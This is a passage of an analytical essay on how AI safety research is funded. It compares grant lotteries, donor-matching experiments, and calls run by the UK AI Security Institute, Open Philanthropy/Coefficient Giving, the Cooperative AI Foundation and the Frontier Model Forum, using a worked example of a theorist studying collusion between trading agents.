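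New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for longer. Its Explorer grants pay NZ$150,000 for research ideas that could have a major impact. From 2013, according to Times Higher Education, an expert panel checked that each idea was innovative and viable, then the council drew winners until the money ran out. In a survey of applicants, supporters of the lottery outnumbered opponents by two to one, though Campus Morning Mail's *Research life's a lottery* quotes the finding that winners liked it more. The scheme was still running in August 2026, when the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026) reported seven new grants to its researchers.

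A lottery also makes it easier to evaluate the effects of funding, because only chance determines which of the applicants who met the quality threshold are funded. Researchers at HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, used the New Zealand draw to compare the later publications, citations and media coverage of 88 people over an average of 3.8 years. The results were inconclusive, which is unsurprising with so few people.

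The British scheme should provide a much larger sample. In its 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. If 60% again passed the bar, more than 470 losers could serve as a comparison group. Grants of £10,000 may be too small to visibly affect anyone's career, but evaluators could also ask the losers whether they did the project anyway, which would measure additionality directly. Earlier research that Boudreau and colleagues cite found that scientists abandoned between a third and a half of their rejected projects.

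One objection to lotteries is that they waste information, since the draw can fund one proposal and reject another that reviewers agree is better in every respect. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) criticises the usual design for this and argues that a funder should never support a proposal while rejecting one that clearly dominates it. A funder could avoid the worst cases by paying for the few outstanding proposals first and drawing lots for the rest. This makes sense if reviewers can recognise outstanding work, but it would bring back the novelty penalty in the choice of those first proposals.

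### The cost of competing

The economic case for lotteries is that competitions use up researchers' time. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, model a call as a contest in which applicants compete by putting work into their proposals. The funder wants research and uses the proposals only to find the best ideas, so much of that work is lost to science. The University of Washington (2019) explains that, in the model, the process becomes inefficient when the funder can support only the top 10% or 15% of proposals.

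In the model, researchers would spend less time on their proposals if, say, the top 40% entered a lottery. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a grant is worth £20,000 to a researcher, and £1,000 of extra work on the proposal would raise the chance of winning from 10% to 20%. The extra chance is worth £2,000, so the researcher does the work. Now suppose the funder draws lots and one in four qualifying proposals wins. If the same work raises the chance of qualifying by ten percentage points, it raises the chance of winning by only 2.5 points. That is worth £500, less than the work costs, so the researcher spends the time on research instead.

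Shorter applications would also help attract people whose work has no buyer. If applying cost the theorist £1,000 instead of £5,000, it would be worthwhile with a one-in-twenty chance of winning rather than one in four.

The British figures suggest treating these predictions with caution. The British Academy hoped to save applicants time, but it now receives about twice as many applications as before the lottery. Unless each application takes less than half as long as it used to, applicants are spending more time in total. From 2026–27, the *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027* makes unsuccessful applicants wait out a round before resubmitting the same proposal, which should reduce the numbers somewhat.

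A funder could save more time by holding the lottery before the review. *Lottery before peer review*, a study of a German programme, associates this order with lower estimated costs and a higher share of women (cited in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, 2026). But the lottery can eliminate good proposals before anyone has read them.

### Matching offers to donors

A funder can also offer a match to donors instead of requiring one from applicants. In *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List (2007) tested such offers in a mailing to 50,083 past donors to an American civil liberties charity. A random third got an ordinary fundraising letter. The others were told that a fellow member would give one, two or three dollars for every dollar they gave.

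The offer of a match raised the share of people who gave from 1.8% to 2.2%. The average donation per letter sent, not counting the match, rose from 81 to 97 cents, an increase of 19%. The increase in the average donation is less certain, since the standard errors imply a 95% interval from about zero to 31 cents. More generous matches made no clear difference. Donations per letter were 94 cents with a one-to-one match, $1.03 with two-to-one and 94 cents with three-to-one.

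If donors gave because the match made their gift a bargain, a more generous match should have raised more money. They may instead have taken the match as a sign that a wealthy donor thought the cause was worth supporting. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the ordinary letter didn't mention such a donor.

Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, separated the effect of announcing a large gift from the effect of matching donations. They worked with the Bavarian State Opera, which wrote to 14,000 of its customers about a music project for disadvantaged children. Some letters didn't mention a large donor, and others said that a donor had already promised €60,000. The rest said that the donor would give up to €60,000 by adding 50% or 100% to each donation.

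| What the letter said | Average donation | Donation plus match |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a large donor | €74 | €74 |
| Large gift already promised, no match | €132 | €132 |
| 50% match | €101 | €151 |
| 100% match | €92 | €185 |

Donors gave the most on average when the letter announced the large gift without a match. With a match, the project received more per donation, but donors gave less of their own money. These averages leave out people who gave nothing, and slightly more people responded to the 50% match than to the plain announcement (4.2% against 3.5%, which could be chance). Per 1,000 letters, the announcement raised about €4,600 and the 50% match about €4,200, so the announcement's advantage is smaller than the table suggests.

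An unconditional gift also gives the project the full €60,000, whereas a match gives it only as much as other donations trigger. Huck and Rasul therefore advise charities to announce a large gift if they can use it as they like. If the donor insists on a match, accepting the match is still better than refusing the money.

Other experiments on matching had mixed results. *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011) found only weak evidence that matching helped in letters to nearly 20,000 past donors. In *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, Huck reports that matching raised total giving by 37% in an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, and attributes this to poorer donors' greater sensitivity to price.

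### Why donors might pay for a theorem

A matching requirement excludes the theorist, who can't earn back the match, but donors don't need to profit from the work. The opera's customers gave money to a project that almost entirely benefited other people's children. If donors gave £200,000 towards the theorem and a foundation matched it, the theorist could do the work without putting in any money. The funding would come from people who care about the theorem's social value, although each might still prefer to let the others pay.

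A funder could raise money for the whole call, by matching donations or making a large initial gift, and let reviewers divide it among the proposals. Theorists wouldn't have to find their own donors. Donors would have to trust the reviewers, but they wouldn't have to understand technical work such as a proof about trading agents.

It is hard to say how much this would raise. Both mailings went to people already connected with the organisation, and Karlan and List left out anyone who had previously given more than $1,000. A safety call might depend on a few donors who give far more than that, and they could respond differently. Neither experiment shows whether the extra donations would otherwise have gone to other charities.

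None of the experiments on reviewers or donors varied the wording, matching rule or eligibility rule of a call for AI safety research. Boudreau and colleagues changed who read the proposals, but every applicant answered the same call. The donor experiments changed what people read before donating, so they can't show whether a different call would persuade a theorist to apply.

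## Records of government calls for AI safety research

The UK AI Security Institute has run three calls for AI safety research. It opened all three within ten months, beginning in October 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The published rules show whether the theorist could have applied. None of the calls formally requires matching funds, but they differ in topic, in who can lead a project and in when the money arrives.

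| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Topic | Protecting society and infrastructure from AI risks, but not work on models themselves | Safe and secure AI, with some preferred areas | Making AI do what people intend and keeping it under control |
| Who can lead | Employees of eligible UK organisations, including firms | Researchers at universities and non-profits in any country | Researchers at universities, non-profits and firms in any country |
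| Grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |
| Payment | Standard terms of the UK research councils | At the end of the project, later changed to monthly in arrears | Monthly in arrears |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 100 in the first three months | Over 800 |
| Projects funded | 20 | None listed by May 2026 | 60 |

### Who can apply to the Alignment Project

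The Alignment Project covers how to stop AI systems from endangering people's collective security even when they try to, and how to build systems that don't try. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* breaks these two problems down into questions for each academic discipline, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The institute invites readers to go straight to their own field and welcomes ideas that aren't on the list.

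This is close to a call that specifies the problem and leaves the method to applicants. Myers found that biomedical scientists rarely apply to calls far from their past work. Arranging the questions by discipline may also help with this difficulty, because an economist can find the economics questions without first learning the vocabulary of AI safety.

The theorem about trading agents would qualify as a topic because, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the funders have no preference between theory and experiments and accept research papers as a project's final product. But a proposal has to pass all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver. In the Air Force's scoring, a brilliant technology could partly make up for poor commercial prospects, whereas an Alignment Project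 proposal that fails on actionability is rejected, however good the rest of it is. The theorist's chances therefore depend largely on whether reviewers accept that the theorem has a route to practical use.

The UK AI Security Institute invites researchers at "any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team worldwide" to apply, but the lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant. This excludes most PhD students from leading a project. Independent researchers can still apply, and the institute decides case by case whether to match them with an organisation that will hold the money.

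The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomes applicants who are only beginning to explore alignment, but the project won't pay for training because it expects teams to have the necessary skills already. Someone from another field, such as an economist who needed a year to learn about AI agents, would have to find other funding for that year.

Universities and non-profits get grants, while a for-profit applicant may instead get venture capital in exchange for a share of the business. UK subsidy rules may exclude an organisation that sells goods or services and has received more than £315,000 of a certain kind of public support in three years.

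Taking a share of the business could deter applicants that a matching requirement does not. A half-funded grant saves the misuse filter's company £200,000, but selling shares at a fair price instead would save it nothing, so it would have no special reason to apply. The audit tool's developer might welcome the investment if investors expect regulators to create a market for audits. A theorist who set up a company would have nothing to offer investors.

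The grants cover 100% of eligible costs. Applicants may add money from other sources but must declare it. Reviewers could take such money as a good sign. Many applicants to the US National Science Foundation believed that its reviewers saw voluntary contributions this way.

### The first round and the missing second one

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The institute therefore shortlisted about one in eight applications and funded roughly six in ten of those, for an overall success rate of at most 7.5%.

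When the UK AI Security Institute announced the winners in February 2026, it described £27 million as the total funding available for alignment research. It later said it had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The exact average award is unclear, but dividing £27 million by 60 gives a rough estimate of £450,000.

Some of the £27 million may not be cash. At the launch, the UK government promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). If the £27 million includes all of those credits, the average cash award falls to about £367,000. This matters for the theory project, because a theorist who works with pencil and paper can't use computing credits to cover living costs.

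A 7.5% success rate would normally put the theorist off. A fully funded grant is worth £20,000 to them, so the chance of winning is worth £1,500, well below the £5,000 cost of a full application. But the first-stage form asks for at most 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. Suppose this takes £500 worth of the theorist's time and the full application takes another £4,000. Only one applicant in eight has to write the full version, so the expected cost is

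£500 + 0.126 × £4,000 ≈ £1,000,

and the theorist applies. These costs are invented, but they show how a two-stage call can attract work with low private value despite long odds.

At least some of the winners resemble the theorist. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues, won funding to apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to the control of AI systems. They will study, among other things, how designers could shape a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets. The results have no obvious buyer. Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit building an AI system with safety as its main design goal, and a third to Stanford researchers who want to make the outcome of AI training more predictable. AI developers might well pay for the Stanford work if it succeeds, since a more predictable training method would also save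 them money.

The call therefore funded theory with no obvious buyer. It is less clear whether the work would have happened without the grants. Well-known professors may have other sources of money, and universities already pay their salaries. The institute does require applicants to explain, in a 200-word budget statement, why their organisation needs the project's help.

The UK AI Security Institute promised a second round for summer 2026. By August it had closed applications and said, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It expects to run further academic grant programmes, which might exclude companies and independent teams if it means "academic" literally.

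This is a loss for the 41 shortlisted applicants who did not win. Each had developed a full proposal with an adviser from the institute, and the rules had allowed them to revise and resubmit it. Applicants who only reached the first stage got no individual feedback, so a theorist among them might not know whether to change the proposal or give up on the subject.

### Cash before payment

A call that pays the whole cost can still demand cash if it pays late. Suppose a project costs C in total, spread evenly over T months, and each payment arrives d months after the end of the month it covers. The most the applicant has to find before the payments catch up is

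(C / T) × (1 + d).

The theory project costs £400,000 over two years, or about £16,700 a month. A charity with £30,000 in the bank can cover this if the institute pays at the end of each month. If the money arrives a month later, the charity needs about £33,300 and can't start. Some delay seems likely, since the institute pays only after applicants report on their milestones.

Shorter projects make this worse. The AI Security Institute recommends 4 to 6 months for projects it funds directly, and 6 to 24 months for the project in general. To spend £400,000 over 6 months, the charity would need nearly £67,000 even with no delay. The institute also checks applicants' finances and rejects those that look unstable, so it might reject the charity before anyone asked how it would cope with the wait.

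Late payment and a matching requirement exclude different applicants, because an applicant who is paid late still gets the money back. The applicant loses only interest, unless the funder rejects a report. A university theorist with an unsellable idea can cope with late payment, but a small charity with the same idea cannot unless it can borrow.

At first, the Challenge Fund would normally pay only at the end of a project, after approving a final report, according to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*. Someone with a £200,000 grant for a year's work would have had to cover the full £200,000 before being paid. Borrowing it gradually at 8% would cost about £8,000 in interest, far less than a 50% match, but few small organisations could get such a loan.

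The AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, published three months after the launch, announced changes based on applicants' feedback. The institute moved to monthly payments in arrears to ease cash flow, particularly for smaller organisations. For the same £200,000 grant, this reduces the cash needed to about £16,700 if payments are prompt. The institute also cut its 12-week targets to two to four weeks for shortlisting and four weeks for a final decision.

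Comparing who applied before and after this change would provide some of the best available evidence on the effect of payment terms. If small charities had stayed away because of cash flow, their share of applications should have risen. The faster decisions would make the result slightly harder to interpret, though there is no obvious reason they would attract charities more than universities.

### Two narrower calls

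The Challenge Fund accepts applications only from universities and non-profits, in any country, so neither the misuse filter's company nor the audit tool's developer can apply. The fund makes additionality an explicit condition by asking for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* puts the budget at £5 million, enough for 25 to 100 grants. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* still listed no winners in May 2026, so outsiders can't judge how well reviewers applied the condition.

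The Systemic AI Safety Grants limit their scope by topic. "Systemic" refers to the institutions and infrastructure that use AI, such as hospitals, courts and power grids. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses misinformation to illustrate the boundary. Retraining a model to make its answers more accurate is out of scope, but finding ways to help people trust legitimate content, even when AI output is unreliable, is in scope.

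This boundary excludes the misuse filter, a change to a model that its developer has good reason to pay for. It would probably also exclude an audit tool that tests models. But the call's examples include testing theories of collusion between AI systems in different parts of the economy, which is very close to the theory project. The theorist would have to add some experiments, since the call favours evidence-based work on risks in the next two to five years.

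Research that no AI developer backs can still have a buyer. Newtons Tree, a health technology company, won a grant for work on overseeing language models in clinics, which hospitals may well want to pay for.

The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports over 300 applications. More than 150 outside reviewers reduced these to 82, an expert panel assessed them, and the institute chose 20. The success rate was at most 6.7%, slightly below the Alignment Project's. At least three of the winning projects study how AI agents interact. One, at the University of Edinburgh, examines their behaviour in competitive and cooperative games. The institute describes this area as exploring how collusion might emerge "without designer intent". This is almost exactly the theorist's question, although the Edinburgh team will study it in game environments.

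The call was open to businesses and charities, but 17 of the 20 awards list a university first. This may be because few companies applied or because reviewers preferred academics, and the list of winners doesn't show which.

The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) required project leaders to work for an eligible UK organisation and allowed up to 30% of a grant, or £60,000 of a full award, to go to partners abroad. A foreign theorist could therefore take part only with a UK-based colleague who would lead the project and report on it. The rules also in effect required a small matching contribution for subcontracted work, because the grant normally paid only 80% of its full economic cost, including overheads such as buildings and administration. A subcontract with a full cost of £50,000 would need £10,000 from another source.

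This call also promised more money later. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* describes a first phase of £4 million from a fund of £8.5 million. In 2025 the institute was directing unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project, and in May 2026 its grants page still mentioned only the first 20 projects. This kind of uncertainty could deter good applicants, because a theorist who changes subject for a one-year grant needs some reason to think there will be another.

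Governments were funding such work before the UK institute existed. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme for research on AI systems that could be shown with high confidence to be safe. The programme specified this property and let applicants choose the methods. The foundation ran it with Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker, combining public review with charitable money. The Alignment Project extends this kind of partnership to AI companies.

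### When AI companies share the bill

OpenAI is the only AI developer whose cash contribution to the Alignment Project is clear. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* reports a contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), or 21% of the £27 million total. Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Anthropic and Microsoft also support the project, but the announcements don't give their amounts. The remaining backers include charities, venture investors, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes.

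These are large sums for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in this area, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the year before the launch. ARIA, a British government research funder, had a bigger programme worth £59 million. AI companies also fund outside research through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 new projects.

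The extra money paid for a substantial part of the first round. The £15 million available at the launch would have covered 33 projects at £450,000 each, and OpenAI's share alone would cover another 12. If the institute would otherwise have rejected those 12, OpenAI's contribution changed who got a grant, whether or not it changed what research happens.

OpenAI's case for contributing fits the economic theory quite well. The company argues that AI developers are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but have no advantage in many other kinds of research. It wants outsiders to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans, partly because today's methods might stop working as AI advances. This is the exploratory work that Trout expects companies to neglect. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI,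 told Computer Weekly in *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* that the grant "complements our internal alignment work". Whether it does depends on how much the funded projects overlap with what companies already do.

The timing of OpenAI's payment also helped theorists, because reviewers had already chosen the promising ones and nobody needed a corporate sponsor to apply. OpenAI says its money did not influence selection and only increased the number of already-vetted projects the fund could support. The arrangement is much like the membership fees that the US National Science Board described.

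The rules give companies more room for influence than OpenAI's account suggests. A selection board makes the funding decisions, but the UK AI Security Institute says each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". A company could use that right in a future round even if it didn't in this one. At the launch, the project's advisory board also included several academics, a Google DeepMind researcher and an OpenAI board member. Such people know the subject well, and the board might give worse advice without them.

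A company that provides a fifth of the funding may influence what gets funded without rejecting any proposals. Officials may hesitate to fund work that would embarrass the company, such as an audit tool that catches developers breaking their own promises, and applicants may avoid proposing it. The institute could partly test for this influence by having reviewers score the proposals before and after learning who the funders are.

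Crowding out is a separate worry. OpenAI might have spent the $7.5 million on outside safety research anyway, in which case the Alignment Project has only changed who distributes the money. That could still be an improvement, because a public body has less reason than OpenAI to favour research that suits OpenAI. The government might also have contributed more if companies had not. The announcements don't show whether either happened, because they record only what each funder gave, not what it would have done otherwise.

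The Alignment Project's terms on ownership are fairly reassuring. Babina and colleagues found that companies often owned the patents from university research they had paid for, but researchers in the Alignment Project keep their intellectual property and give the project a free licence that it can pass on to others. If the audit tool's owner refused to let an auditor use it, the institute could in principle supply the tool itself. Publication is less certain, because the funders settle any restrictions case by case and venture-backed projects may face more of them. The Systemic grants were stricter, requiring researchers to make every reasonable effort to share their findings and to release any software under an open-source licence.

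### The applicants who lost

The Alignment Project turned down at least 740 applications, and the public record contains almost nothing about them. It doesn't show how many came from companies, how many proposed theoretical work, or how many were rejected for breaking a rule rather than for their quality.

Applications came from 42 countries and winners from eight, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If most countries sent only a handful of applications, this gap would be unsurprising even if reviewers had no preference among countries. A country that sent five applications, each with a 7.5% chance, would have no winners 68% of the time (0.925⁵ ≈ 0.68).

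The institute presumably has the records an evaluator would need, including the reviewers' assessments of every eligible outline. The 41 shortlisted applicants who missed out are the obvious comparison group for the 60 winners. An evaluator could ask how many of them did the research anyway and how long it took. The groups are so small that if about half of each had carried out their projects, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The unsuccessful applicants also had weeks of expert help with their proposals, which may have made it easier to find money elsewhere.

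An evaluator could include more people by comparing applicants whose outlines narrowly made the shortlist with those whose outlines narrowly missed it. This would measure the effect of being shortlisted, including the adviser's help, and the evaluator would have to allow for the four in ten shortlisted applicants who got no grant.

The Systemic grants might allow a cleaner test. The institute told applicants it might choose the shortlist partly at random, although it mentioned only reviewers when it announced the results. If it did use chance, then chance alone separated some of the 82 shortlisted applicants from some of the 220 or so who went no further. The institute could ask both groups what became of their research.

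## Records of philanthropic and company-funded calls

Foundations and AI companies also fund safety research, and they can spend money in ways a government would find hard to justify. A foundation can commit millions to a new organisation after a few conversations, or pay people to develop laws that the government in power opposes.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

In 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals: Technical AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 research areas and marks eight as favourites. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy expected to reply to these within two weeks and aimed to decide on full proposals within about two months. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, for anything from access to commercial AI models to a new research organisation.

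The first step took applicants very little effort. Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would take the money, explaining at the launch that the call was partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding.

The list of topics suited the theorist less well. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for three areas and advised applicants to avoid them if they had a choice. Two of the three were conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy did welcome theory about how models learn, but a theorem about when trading agents start to collude fits none of the 21 areas well. The closest one covers AI systems that collude to escape human oversight. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside the list but gave priority to proposals within it.

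Open Philanthropy says the list leans towards subjects its evaluators know and isn't meant to show which research matters most. Sticking to familiar subjects helps a funder avoid paying for work that nobody on its staff can judge, but it also makes an applicant's chances depend on who works there. Jake Mendel, who had worked mostly on mathematical theory, joined the technical safety team in late 2024. In a comment on Mendel's *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), a colleague says that without him the team would have made fewer grants for theory and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The colleague adds that many of the researchers he funded would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. If so, those grants clearly led to safety research that would not have happened without them, but the comment appears under a job advertisement and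 gives no figures.

There is little public record of what the call paid for. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists a $1.1 million grant from the call to Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, for work with outside researchers. Mendel reports that the technical team gave $40 million in 2024 and expected to give over $140 million in 2025, but those totals include grants made outside the call. If the call spent its planned $40 million, that would be less than a third of the expected 2025 total.

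Mendel's main lesson is that funders shouldn't just wait for good proposals. He says he spends most of his time trying to get better ones, by writing calls, pitching ideas to researchers and persuading applicants to be more ambitious. Jason Gross, a researcher, once asked him for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague $1 million, and they founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematical proofs that software does what it should. The founders say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant. Investors then valued the company highly, so it turned out to be more like the audit tool than the theory project. A grant can evidently help create private value as well as fund work that lacks it.

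### Closing a call to look for founders

Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its call for work on AI governance, *Request for Proposals: AI Governance*, was open to anyone in any country. Coefficient Giving suggests spending no more than an hour on the first form and expects a full proposal to take two to six hours. If an hour of the theorist's time is worth £50, seven hours cost £350. A grant worth £20,000 to the theorist would then justify applying even with a 2% chance of winning, though a successful applicant would spend more time answering questions later.

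The audit tool would have suited this call, whose topics included model evaluations and outside audits. The theory project's budget of £200,000 a year was within the range Coefficient Giving preferred for a first grant. But Coefficient Giving favoured people with a track record who worked at or with an established institution, and it generally left projects costing less than $200,000 a year to other funders.

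Coefficient Giving had hoped to keep the call open indefinitely, but closed it in January 2026 so that its staff could spend more time looking for gaps themselves. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post by one of its grantmakers, explains that many important gaps had attracted no good applications. The team now decides which projects are missing, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies, then recruits someone to lead each one and helps them start it. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* advertises for recruiters and offers $5,000 for a successful referral.

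This fits Myers's finding that scientists rarely apply to calls far from their past work. But only Coefficient Giving knows whether it received no proposals for the missing projects or received some and judged them poor. If it turned proposals down, an applicant with different ideas about safety might blame the gap on the funder's narrow-mindedness.

EA Funds (2026), which runs several charitable funds, argues for keeping applications open to everyone because it expects many of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for. Headhunting could still suit projects a funder already knows it wants, such as a scorecard, while open applications could suit ones only the applicant would think to propose, such as a theorem about a risk that nobody else has noticed.

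Headhunting also takes much more staff time per dollar, and staff time is what Coefficient Giving says it lacks. According to the post, if Coefficient Giving hires one grantmaker fewer, millions of dollars will usually go unspent for another year. One commenter doubts this, naming five established organisations that could each use another $10 million. The grantmaker replies that extra money for such groups may fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, or that nobody has had time to investigate them. Coefficient Giving had good reason to stress how much each new employee matters in a post meant to attract job applicants. Still, it closed a call that it wanted to keep, which suggests the shortage is real.

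Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The funder expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

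Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that does rigorous alignment research, much of it theoretical. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. The grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding and will support much work with no obvious buyer. But the theorist could not have found it by looking for calls. The theorist would benefit most easily by getting a job at Resolution or applying for money from its small budget for outside research.

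Coefficient Giving still runs some calls. Its *Project Tailwind* invites people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call of $10 million to $30 million on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. The call excludes the development of new AI tools for specific health problems. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for trainee grantmakers, mentions writing sections of future technical calls. It says that each section usually requires a long literature review and advice from many outsiders, so a well-informed list of topics takes a lot of work to produce.

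### A call for research on interacting AI systems

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 call is the closest match for the theory project. The foundation accepted only proposals on problems among multiple AI systems, or among people and AI systems, in areas it had listed. It particularly wanted work on agents with different objectives, and trading agents from rival companies fit that description. Research on making one system obey one person was generally out of scope.

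Applicants to the Cooperative AI Foundation could live anywhere and didn't need an institutional affiliation or a doctorate, although either could help. They first sent up to two pages and a budget estimate. Those who reached the second stage got detailed feedback and could use it to revise their proposals. The foundation didn't expect to give feedback to anyone it rejected at the first stage.

The foundation's grants had ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000. There was no upper limit, but at £400,000 the theory project would have been the largest so far. The foundation paid overheads only up to 10% of a project's direct costs. If a university calculated that the theory project had £300,000 of direct costs and £100,000 of overheads, the foundation would pay £330,000 and the university would have to cover the other £70,000, an unstated matching contribution of 17.5%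 of the total. A theorist without a university would have few overheads, so the cap might not affect them.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) publishes a list of its grants with their amounts and purposes. The earliest is $500,000 to Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University for a laboratory on the foundations of cooperation among AI systems. The first grant for early-career researchers, 639,830 Swedish kronor (roughly £50,000), went to Sophia Hatz, who works on peace and conflict at Uppsala University. She is developing ways to measure how well AI systems could coerce people or each other. The call therefore reached at least one social scientist whose subject is close to the problem.

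Two grants are not enough to show that specifying the problem brought these people in. The Air Force data suggested that firms did more original work when they chose their own topic, and the foundation may have missed good ideas outside its list, though it invited people to suggest new areas for later calls. The foundation was also wary of commercially valuable work, which gave the filter company little reason to apply.

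### The AI companies' shared fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. It had just over $10 million, some of it from charitable donors, including the foundation Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran it at first. The Frontier Model Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*).

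The first grants, in 2024, weren't open to everyone, and Meridian instead approached researchers who were developing ways to test the most advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* says that the fund would support only research on models already in use, which rules out purely theoretical work. In November 2024 the fund announced a further funding opportunity, and late that year it invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content (material made by AI).

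In December 2025 the Forum announced 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, so at most about one in nine was funded. The average grant was at least $450,000. At least two projects are about interacting AI systems. For example, a University of Toronto team is studying how punishment can regulate groups of language models. Most of the others test models for dangerous abilities or develop defences against misuse, so they are closer to the misuse filter and the audit tool.

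A shared fund is a sensible way for companies to buy such tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes one the fund supported, the Virology Capabilities Test, which helps developers and regulators judge whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. Every developer needs to know this, and one good test can serve them all. Without the fund, each company might have waited for another to pay, or several might have built their own tests. If several would have built their own, the fund saved the companies money but didn't lead to much new research.

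The change of manager matters more for research that could embarrass a developer. The Frontier Model Forum describes the review as rigorous but doesn't name the reviewers. The last deadline was in January 2025, when Meridian still ran the fund, so Meridian may have made some or all of the choices. The Forum, which was founded by four AI companies, will now decide how to spend money meant for independent research. It says the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects on urgent obstacles to progress in safety and security. It gives no reason for the narrow scope, though with so little money left, a broad call would mostly produce rejections. Whether the theorist could benefit depends on whose obstacles the Forum considers urgent.

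### Smaller funds and matching pledges

The Foresight Institute also narrowed its funding. It had planned to give about $5 million a year, with a deadline every quarter, and had begun to specify the kinds of projects it wanted within its four areas, such as open-source software that automates parts of scientific research. In a later notice on its call for security technologies, the institute announced that it was shifting the programme's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in the third-quarter round. The notice gave no reason.

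Such changes, like the UK institute's missing second round, make it hard for newcomers to plan. Newcomers can still apply to some calls. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* describes one from Schmidt Sciences that was open worldwide and offered up to $5 million or more for one to three years.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away Tallinn's money. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of charitable funders in the field, estimates that the fund gave about $35 million through 89 grants in 2025. The fund brings in temporary evaluators for a month or two to recommend grants, so it depends less on permanent staff than Coefficient Giving does.

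A donor like Tallinn can also pledge to match other donors' gifts. If the pledge adds r pounds for each pound from other donors, up to a cap of K, and they give D, the project receives

D + min(rD, K).

Suppose a fund offers the theorist one pound for every pound from other donors, up to £200,000. If those donors give £150,000, the fund adds £150,000, and the £400,000 project is still £100,000 short. An unconditional gift of £200,000 would leave it £50,000 short if the other donors still gave £150,000. In the Bavarian opera experiment, people who donated gave more when the charity announced a large gift without a match.

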